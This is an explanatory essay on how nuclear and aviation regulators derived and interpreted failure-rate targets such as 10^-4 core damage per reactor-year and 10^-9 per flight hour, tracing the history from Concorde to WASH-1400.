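# How nuclear and aviation regulators have interpreted failure targets per reactor-year and per flight hour

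## What a failure rate per reactor-year or per flight hour can mean

Regulators of nuclear power plants and airliners judge designs partly by failure targets, which are numbers for how rarely a particular kind of failure should happen. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) compares reactors with a figure of one core damage accident in 10,000 reactor-years. A reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year, so 100 reactors operating for a year make 100 reactor-years. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) wants any system failure that would kill several people aboard an airliner to be rarer than about one in a billion flight hours. Engineers usually have to calculate whether a design meets such a target, because few fleets run long enough to show it by counting failures.

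A failure rate per reactor-year or per flight hour, which people calculate but rarely check by counting failures, can mean several things. It may be a frequency over many trials, a physical tendency of the machine, a statement of someone's confidence, or a standard for judging the calculation itself. Regulators and their critics have held each of these views since the 1970s, and how they used the numbers depended a good deal on which view they held.

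### Two targets taken apart

A failure target consists of a class of event, a unit of exposure, a number, the evidence that counts, and a consequence for whoever misses it.

The NRC's *SECY-89-102* (1990), a memorandum in which the Commission instructed its staff on safety goals, gives the nuclear figure for core damage, meaning that the fuel overheats and is damaged, as 1 in 10,000 (10^-4) per year of reactor operation. The definition of the event has varied. According to the NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a history published in 2025, the Commission wrote in 1983 of a "large-scale core melt", while its standing panel of outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, in 1987 counted any loss of assured cooling that could end in severe core damage. The wider definition gives a higher number for the same plant. The evidence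 for a plant's figure is a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), which lists accident sequences and combines component failure rates to estimate how often each would happen.

The commissioners called the figure "a very useful subsidiary benchmark" and told the staff not to use quantitative PRA objectives as licensing standards, because the results were too uncertain. A plant whose PRA gives 2 × 10^-4 breaks no rule by that fact alone, but its operator has less freedom to change it. Under the NRC's *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018), an operator who wants to make a change that adds between 10^-6 and 10^-5 to the plant's calculated core damage frequency must reasonably show that the total stays below 10^-4.

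In aviation the words are law and the number is advice. A federal airworthiness rule requires any catastrophic failure condition to be "extremely improbable", and the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), an advisory circular without the force of law, supplies the figure. A failure condition is a state of the aircraft that one or more failures or errors bring about, such as the loss of all hydraulic power. The FAA grades these conditions by severity:

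| Failure condition | Required rarity in words | Average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Major (significant loss of safety margin) | Remote | On the order of 10^-5 or less |
| Hazardous (large loss of margin, or a few deaths or serious injuries) | Extremely remote | On the order of 10^-7 or less |
| Catastrophic (two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft) | Extremely improbable | On the order of 10^-9 or less |

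The last row applies to each catastrophic condition separately. The average probability per flight hour is the number of times the applicant to the FAA predicts the condition will occur over the life of all aircraft of the type, divided by all the hours they will fly. In practice analysts calculate the probability of the condition on a flight of average length and divide by that length. Where the danger exists only in one phase of flight, the FAA has them divide by one hour instead. A landing failure with a probability of 5 × 10^-9 per flight therefore counts as 5 × 10^-9 per flight hour, even for a type that makes five-hour flights, where dividing by the flight length would give 10^-9. "On the order of" has a definite meaning here too. It allows a factor of three, so 3 × 10^-9 may pass, with larger allowances case by case.

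An applicant must show that a catastrophic condition is extremely improbable to get a finding of compliance. Meeting the number may not be enough, because the FAA regards a design that meets the figures as "some, but not necessarily sufficient, evidence". The rule also forbids, with narrow exceptions, any single failure that would lead to catastrophe, however small its calculated probability.

### What the numbers come to over a fleet

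A rate multiplied by exposure gives an expected number of events. A hundred reactors running for 40 years make 4,000 reactor-years, so at a target of 10^-4 core damage accidents per reactor-year, the expected number of accidents is 0.4. If accidents arrive independently and at a constant rate, a fleet exactly at the target has a 67 percent chance of no accident, a 27 percent chance of one, and a 6 percent chance of two or more.

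If an aircraft type flies 10^8 hours in its whole life, a catastrophic failure condition with a rate of 10^-9 per flight hour would occur an expected 0.1 times. That fits the FAA's verbal definition of "extremely improbable", a condition not anticipated to occur in the total operational life of all aircraft of the type. But the risk adds up across conditions. British regulators first reached 10^-9 by dividing a total of 10^-7 among an assumed hundred conditions, and if all hundred were at the limit, the same type would have an expected ten catastrophic accidents in its life.

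The two industries' figures are hard to compare for the same reason. A year has 8,760 hours, so 10^-4 per reactor-year is about 1.1 × 10^-8 per hour. That is about eleven times looser than the aviation figure for one failure condition, and about nine times tighter than the British total for all of them. The second comparison is fairer because a core damage frequency is also a total, covering every accident sequence the analyst has listed. It is still not very fair, because a core damage accident may kill nobody.

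### How an analyst reaches the number

Analysts can't wait 10,000 years to observe a rare event, so they estimate its frequency from failures common enough to count. Suppose that a pipe break drains the cooling water from a reactor, and that fresh water can reach the core through either of two valves, A and B, both normally shut. Only one valve needs to open. As invented figures, suppose that such a break happens once in 100 reactor-years and that each valve fails to open once in 100 demands.

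An event tree starts from an initiating event, here the pipe break, and branches on whether valve A opens and, if it does not, whether valve B opens. Only the path in which both valves fail ends in core damage, and its frequency is 10^-2 × 10^-2 × 10^-2, or 10^-6 per reactor-year. A fault tree works backward from a failure, here "no water reaches the core", to the combinations of causes that could produce it. Valve A and valve B must both fail, so the analyst multiplies their probabilities. Valve A fails if its motor burns out, its power is off, or a mechanic has left it locked, so the analyst adds those probabilities (a good approximation when the causes are rare). PRAs commonly use event trees to lay out the accident sequences and fault trees to find the probabilities at the branches. The FAA also lists fault trees among the methods its applicants may use.

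Multiplying the two valves' failure probabilities is correct only if the valves fail independently. A common-cause failure is one in which a single cause, such as a bad installation, a flood, or a mechanic repeating the same mistake, disables several supposedly independent parts at once. Suppose that one valve failure in ten has a cause that also disables the other valve. The two valves then fail together about once in 900 demands instead of once in 10,000, and the frequency of the path to core damage rises from 10^-6 to about 1.1 × 10^-5 per reactor-year. The NRC lists the modelling of common-cause failures among the matters on which opinions vary, and in this example one such modelling assumption raises the estimate elevenfold. The FAA treats any set of failures that an applicant cannot show to be independent as a single failure, so its ban on catastrophic single failures applies whatever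 the calculated probability.

Even a correct calculation leaves two kinds of uncertainty. Chance variation (aleatory uncertainty) is the variation in outcomes at a known rate. The probabilities of 67, 27 and 6 percent for the reactor fleet would apply even if everyone knew the rate was exactly 10^-4. Uncertainty of knowledge (epistemic uncertainty) is uncertainty about the rate itself, and it is the only kind that more operating experience reduces. In a PRA, it may concern the parameters, such as the valve's failure rate; the model, such as the treatment of common causes; or completeness, meaning the sequences the analyst left out.

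For the parameters, analysts usually write down a probability distribution over the possible rates, often a log-normal, in which the logarithm of the rate follows a bell curve. It suits quantities known only to within some factor. The true rate is equally likely to be above or below the median, and the error factor is the ratio of the 95th percentile to the median. The mean is always higher than the median because a few very high rates pull it up. If s is the standard deviation of the natural logarithm of the rate, the error factor equals e^(1.645s) and the mean equals the median times e^(s²/2).

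If an analyst reports a median core damage frequency of 5 × 10^-5 for a plant, with an error factor of 10, then s is 1.40 and the mean is 2.7 times the median, or 1.3 × 10^-4. The median is half the target of 10^-4, and the mean is a third over it. With an error factor of 3 the mean would be only 1.25 times the median, and with one of 30 it would be 8.5 times, so a less certain analyst reports a higher mean from the same median. Whoever sets a target must therefore specify which summary of the distribution to compare with it.

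### Four readings of the same number

Read as a frequency, a rate of 10^-4 per reactor-year is a claim about how often core damage happens, or would happen, over many reactor-years. The FAA defines average probability in this way, as predicted occurrences divided by total hours. Counting accidents can show that such a claim is wrong, though slowly. Three core damage accidents in 4,000 reactor-years would be strong evidence against the claim, since a fleet at the target rate would have three or more less than 1 percent of the time. A record with no accidents is much weaker evidence that a fleet meets the target, because a fleet five times worse would still get through 4,000 reactor-years without an accident 14 percent of the time. Two competent analysts may reason correctly from different samples and estimate different frequencies, but at least one estimate must be wrong because there is only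 one long-run frequency.

A propensity is the physical tendency of one particular plant, with its own valves and crew, to fail at some rate, whether or not the plant runs long enough for the rate to show. A fleet average can hide bad plants. If ninety reactors have a rate of 10^-5 and ten have a rate of 9.1 × 10^-4, the average is 10^-4. In *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, Kaplan and Garrick (1981) come close to the propensity reading when they consider how often the turbine of one specific power plant shuts down unexpectedly. They define that rate by imagining that they operate the plant for millions and millions of years, and they allow that similar plants have different rates.

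Evidence against a claimed propensity is evidence about the machine itself, such as failed tests or an inspector's discovery that both valves draw on one power supply. Analysts who give different propensities for the same machine disagree about a fact, as they might about the strength of a beam, and at most one is right. One difficulty is that a new valve or a new crew makes a somewhat different machine, so the old record counts for less.

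The third reading treats the number as a degree of belief. Kaplan and Garrick distinguish probability from frequency and use the word probability for a numerical measure of a state of knowledge. In this sense, the analyst with the median of 5 × 10^-5 and the error factor of 10 gives a 31 percent probability that the plant's true rate is above the target. Neither an accident nor a decade without one would refute that statement. A critic can show that the analyst overlooked evidence, that the probabilities are inconsistent, or that rates the analyst gave a 31 percent chance of exceeding some value have exceeded it far more often. The last check works for valves and pumps, which fail often enough for their rates to be estimated, but it hardly works for reactor cores.

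Those who read a failure rate as a degree of belief disagree about whether two analysts may assign different probabilities. Kaplan and Garrick follow the physicist E. T. Jaynes, who held that two people with the same total background of knowledge must assign the same probabilities. The Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti required only that each person's probabilities be consistent with one another, so two people can start from different judgments without either being at fault. This disagreement matters less to regulators than it seems to, because no two analysts share their whole background and Jaynes's condition never quite holds. The NRC accepts the degree-of-belief reading to a limited extent. It allows the distributions on the parameters of a PRA to express the analyst's degree of belief, on condition that the underlying model is correct. An analyst who has left out common-cause failures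 may therefore report a narrow distribution around a figure that is ten times too low.

Finally, the number may be a standard for judging an analysis. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards recommended quantitative goals while admitting that engineering judgment would often be the main or only basis for a decision. It thought the goals could provide "important yardsticks for such judgment". The FAA goes further and denies that its values are accident-rate goals or expectations. An accident does not falsify a number used this way, because the number is not a prediction. There can still be errors if the analyst departs from the accepted method or the regulator chooses a poor value. The FAA has kept its values because aircraft certified with them, together with fail-safe design and qualitative review, have proved acceptably safe in service.

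Competent analysts may well get different results where the method leaves them a choice, so regulators narrow the choice by convention. The FAA publishes probabilities for certain operating and environmental conditions that applicants may use without further justification. The NRC accepts what it calls consensus models, which have a published basis, peer review and wide adoption. Shared conventions make analyses comparable but don't make them accurate, and a plant with an estimate of 8 × 10^-5 under one set of conventions is not necessarily safer than a plant with an estimate of 1.3 × 10^-4 under another.

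The agencies do not keep to one reading, even within a single document. In the 1990 memorandum, the commissioners wrote of core damage frequency and, a few lines later, of "core damage probability". In a later memorandum, the NRC called the same figure a "core damage frequency goal". The FAA defines its quantity as a frequency but declines to treat it as a forecast. If relevant experience indicates that a catastrophic failure condition can occur, the FAA gives that experience priority over the calculation, and a calculated 10^-9 is not enough to show compliance.

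## How aviation arrived at one in a billion per flight hour, to 1988

Early airworthiness rules for aircraft systems contained no failure rates. Tye and Lloyd (1981), in *Is it Safe?*, describe separate requirements for each class of system, which gave some engineering detail and called for duplicate or standby equipment "in a somewhat arbitrary fashion". Vincent (2021), in *Understanding ‘one in a billion’ in aircraft system safety assessments*, quotes an old rule that designers must guard chain sprockets so that the chain cannot jam. An inspector can check such a rule quickly, but it restricts the designer to chains and sprockets and does not indicate how much safety a second chain would add.

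Probability entered British airworthiness through work on aircraft structures. Pugsley recalled in *Structural Safety* that he and his colleague Fairthorne attempted a first paper on airworthiness statistics in 1939. By the time he wrote this, several Comet jet airliners had broken up in flight, two of them in 1954 from metal fatigue, and all designers were concerned in detail with the probability of failure.

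### Automatic landing and Concorde

A pilot who cannot see the runway in fog cannot take over if an automatic landing system fails a few seconds before touchdown, so a fault that would be a nuisance in clear weather may kill everyone aboard. By 1964 the Royal Air Force had bombers and transports that could land fully automatically. That year a minister told Parliament that manufacturers were still developing systems for the Trident and VC10 airliners to meet "the exacting safety standards for civil aircraft operations" (Hansard, 1964).

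The military system had a single channel, meaning one chain of equipment from sensor to controls. Mentour Pilot's *Blind Faith*, a popular history, says this was unacceptable for airliners because one fault could defeat the system, and that the developers worked on systems with several channels with the Air Registration Board, which approved British civil aircraft. *Ear‐to‐ground* (1965), a notice in a trade journal, reported that the Board approved a two-channel system for automatic flare (raising the nose just before touchdown) in the Trident in June 1965, and that 80 passengers landed with it at Heathrow a week later.

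Extra channels made it harder to apply rules that prescribed equipment. When two channels disagree, one of them is wrong, but the disagreement does not show which. A third channel allows a vote, but it also adds connections that can fail. According to Vincent, the authorities changed their method in this period. They stated an expected level of safety instead of prescribing equipment, and the designer had to show by analysis and test that the system reached it. Concorde, which had far more complex systems than earlier airliners, hastened the change.

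### The derivation

In a historical appendix to its 2024 circular, the FAA credits the derivation to the British Civil Aviation Authority, which took over the Air Registration Board's work in 1972. In the standard for Concorde, which the FAA dates to the 1960s, the British regulator started from a severe accident rate of about one per million flight hours, or 10^-6 per hour. It roughly estimated that aircraft systems caused a tenth of these accidents, with the rest due to weather, crews and other causes. The probability of a severe accident caused by systems should therefore be less than 10^-7 per hour.

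The Concorde standard stopped there. It limited the total for all catastrophic failure conditions to 10^-7 and gave no figure for any one of them. To check the total, however, somebody had to analyse every hazard and add up the results, and during Concorde's certification the regulator found this, in the FAA's words, "an onerous and somewhat impractical task". So it assumed that an aircraft had no more than a hundred catastrophic conditions arising from its systems, and gave each an equal share of the total. The whole calculation is:

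10^-6 × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10^-9 per flight hour

Only the first two of these numbers owe anything to accident records.

| Step | Value | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Severe accidents from all causes | 10^-6 per hour | Accident experience, rounded to a power of ten |
| Share due to systems | One tenth | A rough estimate from experience |
| Limit for the systems of a new type | 10^-7 per hour | A policy that new aircraft should be no worse |
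| Number of catastrophic conditions | 100 | An assumption |
| Limit for each condition | 10^-9 per hour | A convention of equal shares |

Even the starting rate is uncertain. Vincent puts it at roughly four accidents per million hours worldwide in the 1970s, though he may be counting different accidents from the FAA. A tenth of his rate is 4 × 10^-7, so a limit of 10^-7 would have required a fourfold improvement. By the FAA's account, the limit held new aircraft to the existing rate. If the FAA is right that the limit dates from the 1960s, it can't have come from Vincent's statistics. If the regulator had started from his rate, aimed only to prevent a worsening, and kept the other steps the same, it would have reached 4 × 10^-9.

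### If there are a thousand conditions

The addition behind the derivation is sound because the probability that at least one of several events occurs is never more than the sum of their probabilities, whether or not they are independent. A hundred conditions, each with a probability of at most 10^-9, therefore have a combined probability of at most 10^-7.

With 1,000 conditions, all at the limit, the total rises to 10^-6 per hour, which equals the assumed accident rate from all causes. If the other causes still produced accidents at 9 × 10^-7, the overall rate would nearly double, to 1.9 × 10^-6. To keep systems within the original 10^-7, the regulator would have to set the limit for each condition at 10^-10, or at 10^-8 if there were only ten conditions.

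These totals are upper bounds. An aircraft with 1,000 conditions may still be well within 10^-7 if most of them are far below their limit, but confirming this would require adding up their probabilities. In its circulars of 1982 and 1988, the FAA set a limit for each condition but no numerical limit for the sum, although the 1988 circular gave the goal as an acceptable overall level of safety, "considering all failure conditions of all systems". The American guidance thus omitted the 10^-7 total from which the British had derived the one-in-a-billion figure.

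The count also depends on how finely an analyst describes the aircraft. At the level of the whole aircraft there are few catastrophic conditions, such as Vincent's examples of an unrecoverable loss of control and the loss of all cockpit displays in cloud. An analyst may also list loss of control separately for the elevator, the rudder, and each stage of flight. Each entry gets its own allowance of 10^-9, so the longer list permits more risk for the same aircraft.

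Lloyd and Tye's *Systematic Safety* (1982), a British book, reaches the same figures by starting from the intention that catastrophic effects should "virtually never occur in the whole fleet life". Ladkin (2024) quotes the passage, which discusses the European rules, in *Difference between software reliability and astrology*, a message to a mailing list on system safety. Lloyd and Tye assume 100 such effects, each with a probability of 10^-9 per flight hour, which gives a total of 10^-7. A fleet of 100 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year flies 300,000 hours a year, so one of the effects might occur about once in 30 years, which they call close to "virtually never".

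This check on whether the figure is reasonable depends on the size of the fleet. Ladkin points out that fleets have grown, and counts 1,115 Boeing 787s in service. At 3,000 hours a year each, the same arithmetic gives one event in three years. Few people would call that virtually never, though the failure rates are the same ones that Lloyd and Tye found satisfactory.

### The American circulars of 1982 and 1988

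For many years American regulators evaluated aircraft systems against a "single fault" criterion. In 1970 they revised the rule to cover multiple faults as well and to require that some failure conditions be "improbable" and others "extremely improbable". The FAA's *System Design Analysis* (1982), an advisory circular that followed the British requirements, assigned numbers to these terms. The FAA replaced it with a second circular in 1988, after working with the European authorities to align their rules.

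| | 1982 | 1988 |
|---|---|---|
| Improbable, in words | Not expected in the life of a single aircraft, but possible in the life of the whole type | Much the same; may occur "occasionally" in the life of the type |
| Improbable, per flight hour | On the order of 10^-5 or less | From the order of 10^-5 down to the order of 10^-9 |
| Extremely improbable, in words | So unlikely that it need not be considered ever to occur, unless engineering judgment requires it | Not anticipated in the whole operational life of all aircraft of one type |
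| Extremely improbable, per flight hour | On the order of 10^-9 or less | On the order of 10^-9 or less |
| Status of the ranges | "Goals" that overlap, because probability estimates are inexact | "Aids to engineering judgment" |

The number for a catastrophic condition stayed the same, but the wording that defined it changed. In 1982, an extremely improbable event was one that an engineer could ignore. From 1988, the definition referred to a specific amount of flying, which readers can compare with the number.

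The verbal and numerical definitions agree for a type that flies 10^8 hours in total, but they differ for a very large fleet. Ladkin puts Boeing 737 deliveries at between 11,000 and 12,000. If 11,000 aircraft each flew 60,000 hours, a failure with a probability of 10^-9 per flight hour would be expected 0.66 times, and the chance of at least one occurrence would be about 48 percent. An applicant could hardly claim not to anticipate such an event in the life of the type. The verbal definition is therefore stricter for the most heavily flown types, and it is the one the FAA later wrote into its regulations.

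In its 1982 circular, the FAA said that analytical tools were to supplement the judgment of its certification staff, not replace it. It generally expected a quantitative analysis for each condition that would prevent continued safe flight and landing, but it exempted designs similar to ones already in satisfactory service, giving the example of a hydraulic system with triple or quadruple redundancy. In the 1988 circular, the FAA wrote that applicants "may" use such an analysis to support judgment, and that they often did so for systems that were complex, novel or had little service experience.

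The FAA had reasons for caution. The difficulty that it met most often in applicants' calculations was the multiplication of probabilities for events that were not independent. Some analysts entered one failure at two places in a fault tree and then multiplied it by itself, so that a probability of 10^-5 became 10^-10. Others overlooked a shared supply of electricity, hydraulic pressure or cooling. (For instruction in fault trees, the FAA sent applicants to a handbook published by the NRC.)

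The numerical estimates also left out human error, because the FAA considered it inappropriate to put a number on mistakes by crews or mechanics in a design analysis. Its staff would instead judge whether people could reasonably carry out the required actions. If a maintenance task passed this test, the analyst was to assume a probability of one that it was done properly. An applicant's 10^-9 was therefore a probability of equipment failure that assumed mechanics made no mistakes in the tasks the analysis relied on.

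### What the average covers

In both circulars the unit is an hour of flight, based on a flight of average length for the type. The FAA now spells out the calculation. An analyst determines the average flight, finds the probability P_k that the condition occurs in flight k, averages these probabilities over the N flights in the relevant period, and divides by the average flight duration T:

average probability per flight hour = (P_1 + P_2 + ... + P_N) ÷ (N × T)

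If every flight is alike and begins with all equipment working, the formula reduces to the probability for one flight divided by the flight's length. The formula sums over flights because a hidden fault may persist from one flight to the next and raise the probability on later flights.

Suppose a system has two independent channels, each fails at 2 × 10^-5 per hour, the crew checks both before every flight, and losing both in one flight is catastrophic. On a two-hour flight, each channel fails with probability 4 × 10^-5, and both fail with probability 1.6 × 10^-9. Dividing by two hours gives 8 × 10^-10 per flight hour, which is within the limit. On a ten-hour flight, both fail with probability 4 × 10^-8, or 4 × 10^-9 per flight hour. The rate is five times higher on the longer flight because each channel has more time to fail before the next check.

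If half the flights last two hours and half last ten, the average flight lasts six hours. A calculation for one six-hour flight gives 2.4 × 10^-9 per flight hour, while the formula, applied to the actual mixture, gives 3.5 × 10^-9. The FAA's present allowance of a factor of three would normally permit at most 3 × 10^-9, so the first figure is within the limit and the second is above it. The FAA asks for a better model where using the average flight is likely to mislead in this way.

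The figure averages over short and long flights, all aircraft of the type, and the time since the last check, so it isn't the risk on any particular flight. It may also average over chance conditions such as severe gusts, if the applicant has data on how often they occur, but not over conditions for which the aircraft is specifically designed. In 1988 the FAA told applicants to assume a probability of one for weather that requires automatic landing, so they can't use the rarity of fog to lower a landing system's calculated risk.

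### Why no single failure may be catastrophic

Neither the British nor the FAA applied 10^-9 to single failures. In 1988 the FAA wrote that a designer should assume the failure of any single element during any one flight "regardless of its probability", and that such a failure should not prevent continued safe flight and landing. If a part's failure would destroy the aircraft, the manufacturer must therefore provide another means of doing the part's job or contain the effects of the failure, even if it calculates a failure rate of 10^-12 for the part.

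The FAA allows a narrow exception, which it tightened between the two circulars. In 1982 it would accept, in unusual cases, that a single fault was not a practical possibility, based on construction, installation and experience. In 1988 it wrote that service experience without the failure "may be extensive, but it can never be enough". The reasoning had to be so plain that any knowledgeable, experienced person would conclude that the failure would not occur. The FAA has since barred probabilistic methods from that judgment.

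*Planning for super safety*, a paper on the history of fail-safe design, bases the rule on the premise that nothing can ever be free of failure, so designers must make failures survivable. Relying on two parts instead of one also makes the target easier to check against evidence. If two independent parts must both fail in a one-hour flight, each can have a failure rate of about 3 × 10^-5 per hour and the pair will still meet 10^-9. In a million hours an operator would see about 30 failures of each part, enough to check the rate. A single part would need a rate of 10^-9, and a million hours without a failure would hardly distinguish it from a part a hundred times worse. The calculation for the pair also assumes that the two parts are independent, but engineers can at least inspect the wiring, pipes and maintenance procedures for shared causes of failure.

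Another argument is that the calculation itself may be wrong. Suppose an analyst calculates a failure rate of 10^-12 per flight hour for a single part, but there is one chance in a thousand that a mistake, such as the wrong alloy or an unexpected vibration, makes the true rate 10^-6. That possibility alone adds 10^-3 × 10^-6, or 10^-9, to the expected rate, so the calculated 10^-12 hardly matters. Mistakes can affect a redundant design too, but a mistake about one part still leaves the other as a backup.

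The rule can reject a single part with an estimated failure rate of 10^-11 per flight hour and accept a redundant pair at 10^-9. This makes sense because regulators have better reason to trust the estimate for the pair. If both figures were known to be true, rejecting the single part would be perverse, since it would cause a hundredth as many accidents.

The FAA's rule for systems does not cover the strength of the airframe. Regulators deal with parts that have no backup, such as wings, under separate structural requirements. Ladkin credits the engineering effort that followed the war and accidents such as the Comet's with stopping wings from coming off commercial aircraft.

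### Which reading the documents support

The documents support two of the four readings, because they define the number as a frequency and use it as a standard for judging an analysis.

The derivation starts from accidents per hour, and Lloyd and Tye test the result by calculating how many years a fleet would fly between accidents. The FAA's verbal definitions refer to what may happen in the life of one aircraft or of a whole type, and its formula also gives a frequency.

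But the calculation an applicant submits is a poor forecast of that frequency, partly by design. It leaves out human error, which makes the figure too low, and for a landing system it assumes constant fog, which makes the figure too high. The FAA explained in 1982 that the ranges were meant to reduce differences in how people interpreted words such as "improbable", and called them a common point of reference. That purpose requires every applicant to use the same conventions, even where these are unrealistic.

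There is little support for reading the FAA's probabilities as propensities, meaning the tendency of one particular machine to fail. The definitions refer to a random aircraft of a type, and the FAA noted in 1982 that its terms "do not define the reliability of specific components or systems". The FAA also did not ask applicants for a degree of belief, such as how confident they were that the true rate was below 10^-9. In 1988 it recognised that failure-rate data were too imprecise for accurate estimates, and it responded by writing "on the order of" and by asking applicants to allow for the uncertainty in a way that did not compromise safety. The single-failure rule comes closest to a judgment about confidence, but the FAA did not put a number on it.

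## The Reactor Safety Study and its core melt figure, 1957 to 1975

The British regulators who derived the one-in-a-billion figure could start from a record of crashes, but American nuclear regulators had no core melts to count. By the mid-1970s, commercial reactors of the usual American type had run for about 200 reactor-years without one. That record is consistent with a rate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, but even at a rate of 1 in 200, the chance of seeing no core melts would be more than a third. Anyone who wanted a figure therefore had to calculate it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), also known as WASH-1400, contained the first full calculation.

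### A worst case without a calculated probability

In 1957 the US Congress was preparing a law on compensation for reactor accidents. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which then both promoted and regulated nuclear power, had Brookhaven National Laboratory estimate how bad an accident could be. Brookhaven's report, WASH-740, estimated 3,400 deaths and $7 billion of property damage in the worst case, in which a reactor suddenly loses its cooling water and the emergency cooling and the containment building both fail.

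Brookhaven had no method for calculating how likely this was. According to *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021), the AEC polled experts and put the probability at around 10^-6 per reactor-year, but conceded that nobody would ever know the exact figure. Some experts refused to give a number because they thought doing so would lend credence to the idea that anyone could arrive at one (Bartel, 2016, *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study*).

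In 1950 a committee of AEC advisers, worried about the plutonium reactors at Hanford in Washington state, thought that proof of a one-in-a-million chance of disaster would settle its concerns. General Electric, which ran Hanford, began trying to estimate the chance in 1953 by combining probabilities along chains of small malfunctions and mistakes. Within eight months it concluded that it could not get realistic results, because its statisticians did not understand reactors, its engineers did not understand statistics, and nobody could think of all the possible chains.

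Congress asked for an update of WASH-740 in 1964. Reactors had grown larger, and the estimated worst case was now perhaps 45,000 deaths, so the AEC also tried to estimate how likely such an accident was. One estimate, based on sparse operating data, put the limit at one major accident per 500 reactor-years, which would still allow two a year in a fleet of 1,000 reactors. Another, which combined judgment with failure data, ranged from 10^-8 to 10^-16 per reactor-year. Even the highest figure in that range is 200,000 times lower than the limit from operating data. The AEC published neither the probabilities nor the update.

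### Why the AEC needed a number

Until 1966 the AEC could argue that the containment building would hold the radioactivity whatever happened inside it. That year its advisers recognised that the molten core of a large reactor might breach the containment. Alvin Weinberg, who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, recalled that from then on reactor experts had to admit that a severe accident was possible and argue that it was very improbable. To support that argument, they needed an estimate of the accident's probability.

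In 1967 the British nuclear expert F. R. Farmer proposed a criterion that did not depend on a single worst case. He plotted the probability of an accident against the amount of radioactive iodine it would release, and drew a limiting curve. If the curve had kept probability times release constant, an accident with ten times the release would have had to be ten times rarer. Farmer made his curve steeper, so that large accidents had to be rarer still, because he believed that people minded one large accident more than many small ones. The aviation table does the same in steps, requiring a catastrophic condition to be a hundred times less probable than a hazardous one.

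American experts did not yet agree on how often a reactor would fail to shut down after a disturbance such as a loss of feedwater. Every plant had a disturbance about once a year. In 1969 E. P. Epler, a consultant to the AEC's advisory committee, estimated that shutdown systems failed about once in a thousand demands, so 1,000 reactors would have about one such failure a year. General Electric put the odds of such a failure at less than one in 400 trillion. Stephen Hanauer, a technical adviser at the AEC, called the company's estimate "nonsense".

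During this dispute the AEC staff first wrote down an informal goal of 10^-6 per reactor-year for a major accident, with 10^-7 for any single scenario. The staff divided a total into shares, as the British had for Concorde, but had no accident record on which to base the total. Wellock points out that nobody could verify such goals without generations of operating experience.

The AEC commissioned the study under outside pressure. In 1970 Senator Mike Gravel of Alaska, a critic of the AEC, asked for the unpublished update. The AEC refused and promised a new study. It was also leaving the worst accidents out of its environmental impact statements because it judged their probability to be 10^-8, and the new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) wanted more than judgment to support that figure. In March 1972 Hanauer met Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering at the Massachusetts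 Institute of Technology, and the AEC then chose Rasmussen to direct the work. The AEC's general manager hoped that it would "bury WASH-740". Before anyone had calculated the nuclear risks, one commissioner, James Ramey, had the staff add a section to the plan comparing them with the risks of cars, aircraft and elevators.

### How Rasmussen's team calculated the rate

About 60 people worked on the study for three years, and it cost about $4 million. They examined Surry Unit 1, whose reactor keeps its water under enough pressure to prevent boiling, and Peach Bottom Unit 2, whose reactor boils its water. Each was the largest plant of its type about to start operating.

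The study team had planned to rely on fault trees. It found that they worked well for estimating how often one system fails but not for tracing how an accident unfolds across several systems, so it adapted the decision trees that business analysts used and called them event trees. In the team's simplified example, a large pipe breaks, and the analyst asks in turn whether electric power, emergency cooling, the removal of radioactivity and the containment work. Four yes-or-no questions give 16 sequences. But nothing else can run if the power fails, and removing the impossible sequences roughly halves the number.

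Fault trees supplied the probability at each branch, and the analysts carried each tree down to parts for which failure data existed.

A few hundred reactor-years were too few to give failure rates for most components, so the team used data from coal- and oil-fired power stations and chemical plants, and asked specialists how much to raise the rates for parts exposed to radiation and hot steam. For most rates, the top of the uncertainty range was 10 or 100 times the bottom, or a factor of about 3 or 10 either side of the middle. For a few, it was 1,000 times the bottom. The team used log-normal distributions for all the rates and reported that the exact shape made little difference.

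A computer then carried these uncertainties through the trees by the Monte Carlo method. It drew a rate for each component at random from that component's distribution, calculated the system's failure probability, and repeated this many times. The spread of the calculated probabilities gave the uncertainty of the result.

This procedure can yield a result that is less uncertain than its input data. Suppose that ten accident sequences contribute equally to the total and that each estimate may be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. If the errors are independent, the high ones partly offset the low ones, and the total is uncertain by only about a factor of three. If one mistaken judgment about operators affects all ten, the errors don't offset each other, and the total is still uncertain by a factor of ten. The width of the final uncertainty band therefore depends on which errors the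 analyst treats as shared.

The team considered common-cause failures the most uncertain part of its work and looked for them at every stage. It reported that its estimates for whole systems closely matched experience wherever measurements existed, which is the study's best evidence for its method. It could not make the same check for complete accident sequences. The team acknowledged that it could not prove its list of sequences complete, and it left out sabotage because it found no convincing way to estimate how likely it was.

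### One in 20,000

The Reactor Safety Study added up the probabilities of the core melt sequences and got about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, or 5 × 10^-5. For the 100 reactors that the team expected to be running by about 1980, that is a 1 in 200 chance of a core melt each year. The executive summary describes the figure as the probability "on the average" but does not specify whether the average is over plants or over the team's own uncertainty. The mean of a wide distribution can be well above its median.

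Notes under the summary's graphs give an uncertainty of a factor of five either way for the plotted probabilities of reactor accidents. Applied to core melt, that factor gives a range of 10^-5 to 2.5 × 10^-4, which includes the NRC's later figure of 10^-4. In 1978 the Lewis Committee concluded that the team had understated its uncertainties.

The Reactor Safety Study extended its results from two plants, Surry and Peach Bottom, to 100. Both dated from 1966 designs and later plants had to meet stricter requirements, so the Nuclear Regulatory Commission reasoned that the extension was more likely to overstate the risk than understate it. For the same reason, the study team refused to multiply its figure by the 1,000 reactors then forecast for the year 2000. This reasoning applies to the average plant and does not rule out a few plants much worse than the rest. A sample of two gives almost no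 information about how widely plants differ.

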